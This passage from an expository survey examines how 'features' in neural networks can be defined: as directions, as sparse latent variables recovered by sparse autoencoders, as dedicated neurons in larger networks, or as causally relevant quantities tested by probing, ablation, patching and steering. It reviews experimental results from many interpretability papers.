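The definition is easy to apply to a concept already chosen. Given labelled examples, a researcher can fit a probe to get a reading direction, or subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it to estimate a writing direction. The researcher has to specify which direction they mean, which layer it is in, and how to measure angles if the conclusion depends on them. The definition does not help researchers find unlabelled features, because every direction satisfies it.

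Defining features as directions can be circular, depending on which term is defined first. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions, which assumes that we already know what the features are. Defining features as the directions in a linear representation would then be circular. Garg and colleagues avoid this by first defining features as functions of the text, but "direction" then describes how a network stores a feature, not what a feature is.

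The direction definition is a better source of predictions than the one based on names. Its claim that every feature is one-dimensional was precise enough for the circles to count against it. Its claim that features add and scale also yields predictions, as long as researchers fix the list of features before the experiment. This second claim fails in the small recurrent networks, but it has held up well enough in large language models for probing and steering to work on many concepts, which supports Smith's weak version. Nobody has a good test of the strong version for a large model, because a failed search for a direction could mean either that the model stores the concept another way or that it lacks the concept.

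## Can a feature be defined as a sparse latent variable?

Many different sets of directions can add up to the same activations. One way to narrow the choice is to assume that only a few features from a large set are present in any one input. On this view, a feature is a latent variable, a quantity that helps cause the data but is not observed directly.

### From photographs to activations

The approach goes back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on natural images, known as sparse coding. They treated a small patch of a photograph, *I*, as a weighted sum of patterns *φ*ᵢ. They then searched for the patterns and weights *a*ᵢ that made this total as small as possible:

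‖*I* − Σ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ‖² + *λ* Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. *S* is a penalty that is lowest when a weight is zero, so the second term favours using few patterns. *λ* sets how much this matters relative to accuracy. The search produced oriented edges, which makes sense if each patch contains only a few of the possible edges.

Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained them on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues later used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet:

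| Part | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | *f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ) | One vector and a threshold are enough to read each feature, and its value is never negative |
| Decoder | **x̂** = **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ | Each feature has one direction, and features add and scale |
| Accuracy term | ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² | The largest parts of an activation matter most, whether or not later layers use them |
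| Sparsity term | *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**)‖**d**ᵢ‖ | Few features are present at once |

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of the last two terms, averaged over many activations. The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by combining tiny values with long vectors. A popular variant called TopK drops the sparsity term and keeps only the *k* largest values for each input.

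Bricken and colleagues deliberately kept the encoder simple because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself could not access. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats this simplicity as a weakness, because such an encoder probably cannot find the solutions that are provably unique. The disagreement is partly about whether the latent variables should be whatever explains the activations most economically or only what the network can access.

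### Three meanings of "latent"

Researchers use the word for three different things:

- causes in the world, such as the position of the sun when someone took a photograph;
- variables of the activations, which are the values *z*ᵢ in the formula that builds an activation from directions;
- the latents that a particular training run returns.

Causal representation learning studies causes in the world. As Joshi and colleagues explain, it usually assumes that some true variables **c** produced the observations **x** through an unknown process, **x** = *g*(**c**), and investigates when one can recover **c** from **x**. A network's activations might have no variable for the sun's position, even though it is a real cause. A training run might also return a mixture of two variables that the network represents separately.

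Inferring one of these from another requires a proof or an experiment. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a link between the activations of a trained classifier and causes in the world. Suppose the part of the activation that the classifier uses is *A***z**, where at most *k* of the causes in **z** are non-zero, and any 2*k* columns of *A* are linearly independent. Then only one such **z** fits the activation. If two different vectors **z** and **z′** both fitted, *A*(**z** − **z′**) would be zero. Since **z** − **z′** has at most 2*k* non-zero entries, some set of 2*k* columns would then be linearly dependent. The paper shows that, under its assumptions about the data, a trained classifier has this property if the ideal one does.

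The theorem guarantees a unique answer, but a sparse autoencoder may not find it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features the autoencoders recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones.

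When all the features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of autoencoder recovered 3 of 3,200. So a dictionary can reproduce activations fairly well without containing the features that compose them, even when each activation is a sum of a few features.

### Splitting and absorption

The latents depend on the size of the dictionary. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting. It need not be a problem, since all four latents are easy to understand, but a count of the network's base64 features would be one using the smaller dictionary and three using the larger.

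Feature absorption is more troublesome. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that a general latent can stop firing in cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the activation for "short" contains both. Using two separate latents gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent pointing along the sum of the two vectors reproduces the activation just as well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces its loss by building "starts with S" into the latent for "short", so that the general latent doesn't fire on that word.

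Chanin and colleagues first produced feature absorption in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was active.

They then found the same thing in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent before switching it off. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and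 more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption may explain some of the gaps in sensitivity that researchers have found in latents with clear human labels.

The opposite can also happen, with a general latent replacing specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this pays off if each active latent costs a fixed penalty *λ*. Suppose *k* related features, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", are active together. Separate latents cost *λk*. A shared "fruit" latent costs *λ*, plus an error of *α*² for what is distinctive about each fruit. The shared latent is cheaper if *λ* + *α*²*k* < *λk*, which means

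*λ* > *α*²*k*/(*k* − 1).

With three fruits and *α* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings tested. By choosing *λ*, the researcher partly decides whether the dictionary contains fruit or apples.

One response is to build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) requires specific latents to be linked to general ones, both in when they fire and in how they reconstruct the activation. It finds more such pairs than earlier designs, but it rests on a stronger assumption, that features form a tree as well as being sparse.

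### Training twice on the same data

An autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If its latents are variables that the network under study itself uses, autoencoders trained on that network with different seeds should learn mostly the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair latents across the two autoencoders with the greatest overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by its reading vector and matching by its writing vector gave the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% in a larger pair with 131,072 latents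 trained on Llama 3 8B.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of latents that appeared in just one dictionary, which was still about 35% with nine seeds. Many of these latents had good labels, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a close match in the others. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results varied with the type of autoencoder:

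| Type | Average number active | Variation reproduced | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

More training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share for TopK levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But they mattered much less than the stable ones. They fired less often, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

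The unstable latents pointed in different directions in each run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide up a plane. A circle like the one for the days of the week might cause the same instability in a real model. In such a region, only the subspace as a whole is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

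Unlike label scores, stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When the team replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability is therefore a useful sign that a latent reflects something the network learned. It is not proof, because the table shows that researchers can also get more stable latents by changing the type of autoencoder and accepting a less accurate dictionary.

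### Can latents be broken down further?

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the writing vectors of the 49,152 latents in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2. The meta-SAE was trained to rebuild each vector from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time.

The vector for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to identify that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

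Leask and colleagues attribute compound latents to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents could have one for each combination and would need only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but each of its latents combines a colour and a shape that the network represents separately.

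The experiment is strong evidence that latents aren't always indivisible, but weaker evidence about whether the network has a separate variable for Einstein. The meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variation in the writing vectors, so much of each latent may be specific to it. A network with a separate variable for Einstein could also give it a vector that points partly towards "scientist", so that later layers treat Einstein as a scientist without extra computation.

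### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that networks have atomic features and state it more precisely. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from some dictionary, and that the dictionary's vectors are different enough for the values to be recoverable. They prove that no other such dictionary can describe all the activations using fewer features at a time. Any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

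In one example, a person often sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own and has to call it something like "tree-and-pavement without the pavement". Separate words are better once the situations are varied enough.

The proof requires that every combination of *K* features occurs and that their strengths vary independently. The colours and shapes do not meet this condition if each is only present or absent. If blueness could vary while squareness stayed the same, a single "blue square" latent could no longer reproduce every activation. Whether compounds are a better code than their parts therefore depends on the data as well as the network.

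Peng and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will hold the most common ones. This predicts that latents should persist as dictionaries grow, and that dictionaries trained on different data should overlap. General features that disappear through splitting should also return once the dictionary is large enough for both them and their more specific versions. The team tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

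- About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.
- In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the largest two sizes were best at recovering features at every level. Some general features did vanish and then return.

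The last result is the most impressive, because the usual account of splitting does not predict it. In a comment under a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith wrote that nobody seemed to have found signs of dictionaries converging on a true set of features, even in toy models. There are now some signs of such convergence, but 30% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries did not persist, and the team did not test models that generate text.

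Here, an atomic feature is one that the most economical dictionary has to include, so "Einstein" could be atomic even though people can analyse the idea into "German" and "scientist". On current evidence, the latents from a single training run can be split further. Many variables of the activations could still be atomic in the sense that splitting them would make the code less economical.

### How many features are there?

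In an update from Anthropic in July 2024, Olah argued that even the largest dictionaries miss most features. A dictionary of 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter, since they may be too rare for researchers ever to observe directly.

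Making dictionaries larger has not made them easy to find. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, but roughly 65% of them never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team did find that the rarer a concept is in the data, the larger a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. This fits Olah's account, but it would be stronger evidence if dictionaries gave latents only to things the network represents separately. Smith points out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that a wide enough dictionary could have one latent for every data point, which would tell us nothing.

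Smith's main objection is to the step from "the model knows about this coffee shop" to "the model has a variable for this coffee shop". The objection draws on Dennett's argument for tacit knowledge. A chess player may picture the board explicitly, but choosing a move on the imagined board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If every piece of knowledge needed another explicit representation, the process would never end. At some point the player must simply be disposed to respond correctly. A player can therefore know how knights move without storing the rule as a separate item.

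A language model might know about the coffee shop in the same way. Its weights could make it produce the right name when a question mentions the right street, without any one variable standing for the shop. Or it could combine variables for the street, the neighbourhood and coffee, as in the example of colours and shapes. Dennett's argument shows that some knowledge must be tacit, so we can't count a network's features by counting the facts it knows. But it doesn't show which knowledge is tacit, so Olah could still be right about the coffee shops.

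The difference matters for anyone who hopes to make a model safe by checking all its features. Better methods might find features that are missing because they are rare, but no dictionary, however large, will have a latent for a dangerous tendency that is tacit. Smith thinks finding features is still useful for showing that a model represents something worrying, but not for guaranteeing that it doesn't.

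### Applying the three tests

How operational the definition is depends on what "latent" means. If it means a unit learned in a training run, anyone can list the latents once they have chosen the data, dictionary size and sparsity level. If it means a variable of the activations, researchers can check whether a latent reappears across seeds and dictionary sizes, a reasonable but inconclusive test. If it means a cause in the world, they can rarely check unless they made the data themselves.

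Peng and colleagues define features as the members of the most economical dictionary. The definition need not be circular, because nobody has to know the features beforehand. Finding them is harder, because the autoencoder's sparsity has to suit the number of features actually active at once, which nobody knows. Their simulations suggest that there is some leeway in the choice of sparsity.

The definition also makes better predictions than one based on directions alone. It implies that the same common latents should reappear across training runs, and many do. A latent's failure to reappear is harder to interpret, because the latent may not have been a feature or the second run may have missed it. Most of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders missed features that were known to be present.

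## Can a feature be defined as what a large enough network would give its own neuron?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder belong to a second network that researchers train to describe the network under study. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network "will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing", even if the network under study has no such neuron.

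This definition is meant to exclude mixtures such as "cat plus car", which would count as features if any function of the input did. It is also meant to include properties people do not understand, which a definition based on nameable concepts would leave out. It excludes "cat plus car" as long as large networks have one neuron for cats and another for cars.

### A small network that imitates a larger one

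The definition depends on a theory about superposition. In a space with *n* dimensions, at most *n* directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. A layer can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some interference: when one feature is present, others appear slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

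They built a toy model to see whether training produces this kind of compression. A list **x** of *n* numbers represents the activations of the imagined larger network. Each number is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity), and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The toy network compresses the list into fewer numbers, **h** = *W***x**, and then tries to rebuild it:

**x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

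Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, *W*ᵀ reads along the same directions, and **b** is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the loss

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²,

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* costs. With five features of varying importance and only two dimensions, the result depends on the sparsity:

| Sparsity | What the network stores |
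|---|---|
| 0% (every feature always present) | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon |

A simpler case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, and each is present with probability *p*. The network could store only one feature and always output the average value of the other, which gives an expected squared error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Or it could store them in opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1 and no offset. When only one feature is present, the other gets a negative value, which ReLU turns into zero. Errors therefore occur only when both are present, and the expected error is *p*²/3. Storing both has the lower error when *p* is below 4/7. At 80% sparsity (*p* = 0.2), the error is about 0.013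 for storing both features and 0.057 for storing only one.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If all the vectors have length 1, a feature with a value of 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to each neighbour's reading and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the other two. With no offset, the network's output is as follows:

| Features present (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
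|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The network can remove the errors in the first row by lengthening the vectors to about 1.2 and using an offset of about −0.45, but a feature with a value of 0.5 then comes out as 0.28. The second row is worse, because the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. At 90% sparsity, such mistakes are rare because two or more of the five features are present only 8% of the time. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would be present 81% of the time.

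The toy model is good evidence that superposition can arise from ordinary training. It can't show what a feature is, because the experimenters supply the features as the entries of **x**. Elhage and colleagues point out that toy models can be studied because their features are known, and that nobody has a list of the features in a real network.

### Does the definition presuppose features?

Elhage and colleagues admit that their definition is slightly circular, and the circularity seems to lie in the word "dedicate". If a dedicated neuron must respond to no other feature, we need to know what the other features are. If we drop that condition, every neuron is dedicated to something, even if it is only "cat or car".

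The definition can avoid circularity by mentioning only neurons. If we train many networks of increasing size, a function is a feature if every network above a certain size has a neuron that computes it, at least approximately. We don't have to decide beforehand whether "cat or car" is one feature or two. If the larger networks have separate neurons for cats and cars instead of one neuron for both, "cat or car" is not a feature.

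Lewis Smith argues in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the definition makes sense only if such properties of the input are real and a large enough network would represent each one separately. The version that mentions only neurons does not require us to assume a set of properties, because the networks determine the set. But we still have to assume that different large networks would give neurons to the same properties, and that these properties would not be mixtures.

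Networks trained on similar data might contain the same mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues considered detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing networks, which would work if each network grouped features at random. But in their toy models, the grouping depended heavily on which features occurred together. When two features always appeared together and there was room for only one, the network stored their sum and discarded their difference. Larger networks might separate the two features, but defining "large enough" as the size at which neurons stop responding to mixtures would make the definition circular again.

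### Larger in which way?

The comparison with a larger network is also underspecified, because networks can grow in different ways and their neurons can apply different nonlinear functions. In another toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each input feature, which could now be negative. With three features and six neurons, the network used one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Although the network had more neurons than features, no single neuron fully represented any of the three features. One could reply that "*x* is positive" and "*x* is negative" are the real features, but that would mean the experimenters had misidentified the features they put in.

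The opposite happens in many recent language models, where a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and each sign corresponds to a different input direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each neuron as two features.

The strength of a training penalty also affects which properties get a neuron. A penalty on the total activation removes superposition from the toy model, but it does so by eliminating features below some level of importance.

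In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say that something is a feature if there is a model size at which it gets its own neuron. They expect any given feature to get one eventually as models grow, provided that some features matter more than others. But they think arbitrarily large models can have a large fraction of their features in superposition. There may therefore be no single network large enough to give every feature its own neuron.

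A property could also have its own neuron in one network but not in a larger one. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and coauthors imagined a capital-letters neuron that a larger model replaces with several narrower ones. "Capital letters" is then a feature if the definition requires the neuron at only one suitable size, but not if it requires the neuron in every larger network too.

Extra neurons may not be enough to give each feature its own neuron. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Victor Lecomte and coauthors that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a possible case in which the features' directions are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Such a layer has no superposition, yet every neuron in it could still respond to several features.

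### A neuron for every example

A network with more neurons than training examples could, in principle, use one neuron to recognise each example. "Being the 4,017th photograph in the training set" would then be a feature. Smith raises a parallel objection to very wide sparse autoencoders and credits it to Leo Gao, then at OpenAI.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found something similar in toy models trained on limited data. Their inputs had 10,000 possible features, each present 0.1% of the time, and the network compressed them into two dimensions. With few training examples, the feature directions looked jumbled, but the compressed examples formed a regular polygon. The network was storing examples the way the earlier toy models stored features. With thousands of examples, it instead stored five of the features as a pentagon and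 largely ignored the rest. In between, its structure was messy, and adding data first worsened its performance on new inputs, then improved it.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the result, found that the switch happened after each feature had appeared about ten times. Jermyn also trained a model on 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times, and the repeated example took the place of one of the five features.

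A defender of the definition can reasonably reply that neurons for single examples would not recur "reliably" across networks, because networks trained on different samples would memorise different examples. But this reply makes features depend on the amount of data. A person mentioned only three times in the training text might get a neuron in no network, or only in networks that have memorised those passages, but might get one reliably if the text were a hundred times longer. The definition therefore needs to specify how the amount of training data should grow with the size of the network.

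The experiment is limited evidence about neurons. Its compressed layer had no neurons in the strict sense, because it applied no nonlinear function to individual coordinates, and its main results came from varying the amount of data rather than the size of the network. It still shows that training can make a network store things that nobody would want to call features.

### Neurons in real language models

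If the theory is right, networks should give more properties their own neurons when they have more neurons, or when spreading information across neurons hurts performance more. The curve detectors fit the definition well, since they appear in many vision models. Language models are a harder case, because Gurnee and coauthors found that concepts tended to occupy fewer neurons in larger models, but not all concepts did.

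Recent work has found neurons in language models more useful than many researchers expected. Most of these neurons are in MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron and then mix the neurons together to produce an output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were wrong to use coordinates of that output, because nothing makes the individual coordinates special. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits found in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are", and latents from sparse autoencoders did no better.

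Two hundred neurons for one ability is still far from one neuron per feature, although the ability may involve many features. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same model for small groups of neurons that work together on many different texts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model favour words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average. But after the team switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers, removing any one of the six barely changed the predictions.

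This property has six neurons that can partly replace one another. If the definition strictly requires a single neuron, the property would not yet be a feature, which seems wrong, since the model uses more neurons for it than the definition requires. The definition could allow small groups of neurons, but it would then need a limit on their size, because any direction in a layer is a combination of some group of neurons.

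It is also unclear how much of a model works this way. For 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 neurons that could account for the contribution of at least one layer. With shuffled groups, the figure was 3%. The method covers only the last token of each prompt and could miss many groups, so finding none for the remaining prompts is not evidence that none exist.

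Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as the latents when judged only by the texts that activated them most, but clearly harder when judged over their full range of activation. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their toy models, where many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Whether such a neuron counts as dedicated to its main feature depends on how much of its weaker activity we ignore.

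Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the language model Gemma 3 4B a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red". They found three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no neuron just for red. Some transcoder latents responded only to red, by combining two to four neurons. A defender of the definition can always reply that the model is too small to give red its own neuron.

Comparing models of different sizes should help answer this question, but the results are easy to misread. Across four Gemma models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights, the share of transcoder latents that closely matched a single neuron rose from 3.6% to 17.7%. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the larger models having more neurons while the number of latents stayed the same. The trend therefore doesn't show that neurons respond to fewer things in larger models.

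Mixture-of-experts models provide a better test. They divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token, so extra neurons add little compute. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases. They found such neurons for almost none of the phrases in ordinary models, but for 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. This fits the prediction, though the comparison rests on one model that also differs from the others in more than its number of neurons.

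Another way to discourage superposition is to force most of a network's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so it is harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret many of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

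These results support the view that superposition arises partly because ordinary training does little to discourage connections between neurons. They also suggest that the definition may be wrong to refer to size, since the training method is what makes the sparse networks easier to interpret. A weight-sparse network might use different features from an ordinary one, even if both predict text equally well.

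*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* offers a possible way to check. It describes training a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, together with linear maps that convert activations between the two. Text prediction still works well when some layers come from one network and some from the other. The maps could be used to find which direction in the ordinary network corresponds to a given neuron in the sparse one. This may be the closest anyone can get to observing the larger network in Elhage and colleagues' theory, although training the sparse network alongside the ordinary one might create matches that would not otherwise exist.

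### How well does the definition do?

Researchers can use this definition to show that something is a feature by finding its neuron in many large networks, as they did with curves, but they can't use it to rule a feature out, because an even larger network might have a neuron for it. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition does not help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition, which they consider much more common.

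Something can meet this definition even if the network under study does not represent it. In the toy model with no sparsity, three of the five features are missing, but they still count as features because a larger network would have neurons for them. Determining what a particular network represents therefore requires a further test.

The definition need not be circular if it refers only to neurons that recur across large networks. But it then depends on networks that nobody has trained, and on unstated choices about their design and data.

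The claim that every feature eventually gets its own neuron is nearly unfalsifiable because it sets no limit on how large the network may need to be. A testable claim is that networks dedicate more neurons to single features when neurons take fewer resources or connections take more. The results so far mostly support this, but it could be true even if many of the properties that networks use never get their own neuron.

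## Must a feature change what the network does?

A network can carry information that it never uses. Barez and colleagues exclude such information by requiring a feature to be causally relevant to its concept. On this view, a property that a probe can read from an activation is not a feature unless the network uses it. Two experiments from 2020 show why a successful probe is not enough to identify a feature.

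### Decodable but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For one type of network, a probe could still tell past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When such a network started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

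A property can therefore be decodable even if training never rewarded the network for tracking it. But the finished network might still have used tense in some way. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the final layer's activations.
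2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always giving the commonest answer.
4. Pass the altered activations on and measure how well BERT predicts words.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
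|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

BERT's predictions depended on parts of speech but apparently not on phrase boundaries, although probes could detect both. The task was easy, however, because the word BERT had to predict was visible in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A feature can therefore be called unused only from a given layer onwards and for a given task.

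*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original removal method was imprecise. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. Two newer methods did not have this problem. Removing too much can make a property look more important than it is, but that would not explain why removing phrase boundaries did so little harm.

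### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers use three main interventions to test whether a direction matters:

- In ablation, they run the network, set the reading along the direction to zero or to its average, and check whether the output gets worse.
- In patching, they save the reading from one input and insert it while the network processes another. For example, they might save a reading from "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert it during "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.
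- In steering, they choose a strength, add that amount of the direction to the activation, and see how the output changes.

Take the invented car photograph from earlier, with the activation (3, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Intervention | New activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Ablation to zero | (1.92, −1.44) | 0 |
| Patching from the cat photograph | (4.92, 2.56) | 5.0 |
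| Steering with a strength of 10 | (9, 8) | 11.8 |

Ablation tests whether the network needs the information, and patching tests whether a different value leads to the matching output. Steering tests only whether the network can respond to the direction. It is the weakest evidence that the network normally uses the direction, because the steering strength can exceed anything that occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

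### Two latents for "green"

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described two latents that looked almost the same but had different effects. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose latents can contribute to several layers. The researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". Both latents fired on the same token of the question, in similar middle layers. Both directly promoted words for green, and the texts that activated them most were similar, mostly computer code about the colour green.

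Inhibiting latent B changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting latent A did not change it. To find out why, the researchers ranked each latent's connections to later latents by their weights and by how often the two connected latents were active together. Latent A connected mainly to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours in web pages. Latent B connected to latents for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green".

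This suggested a prompt on which latent A should matter. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, inhibiting latent A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The researchers had therefore used the connections to predict an effect that they had not seen in the texts and promoted words.

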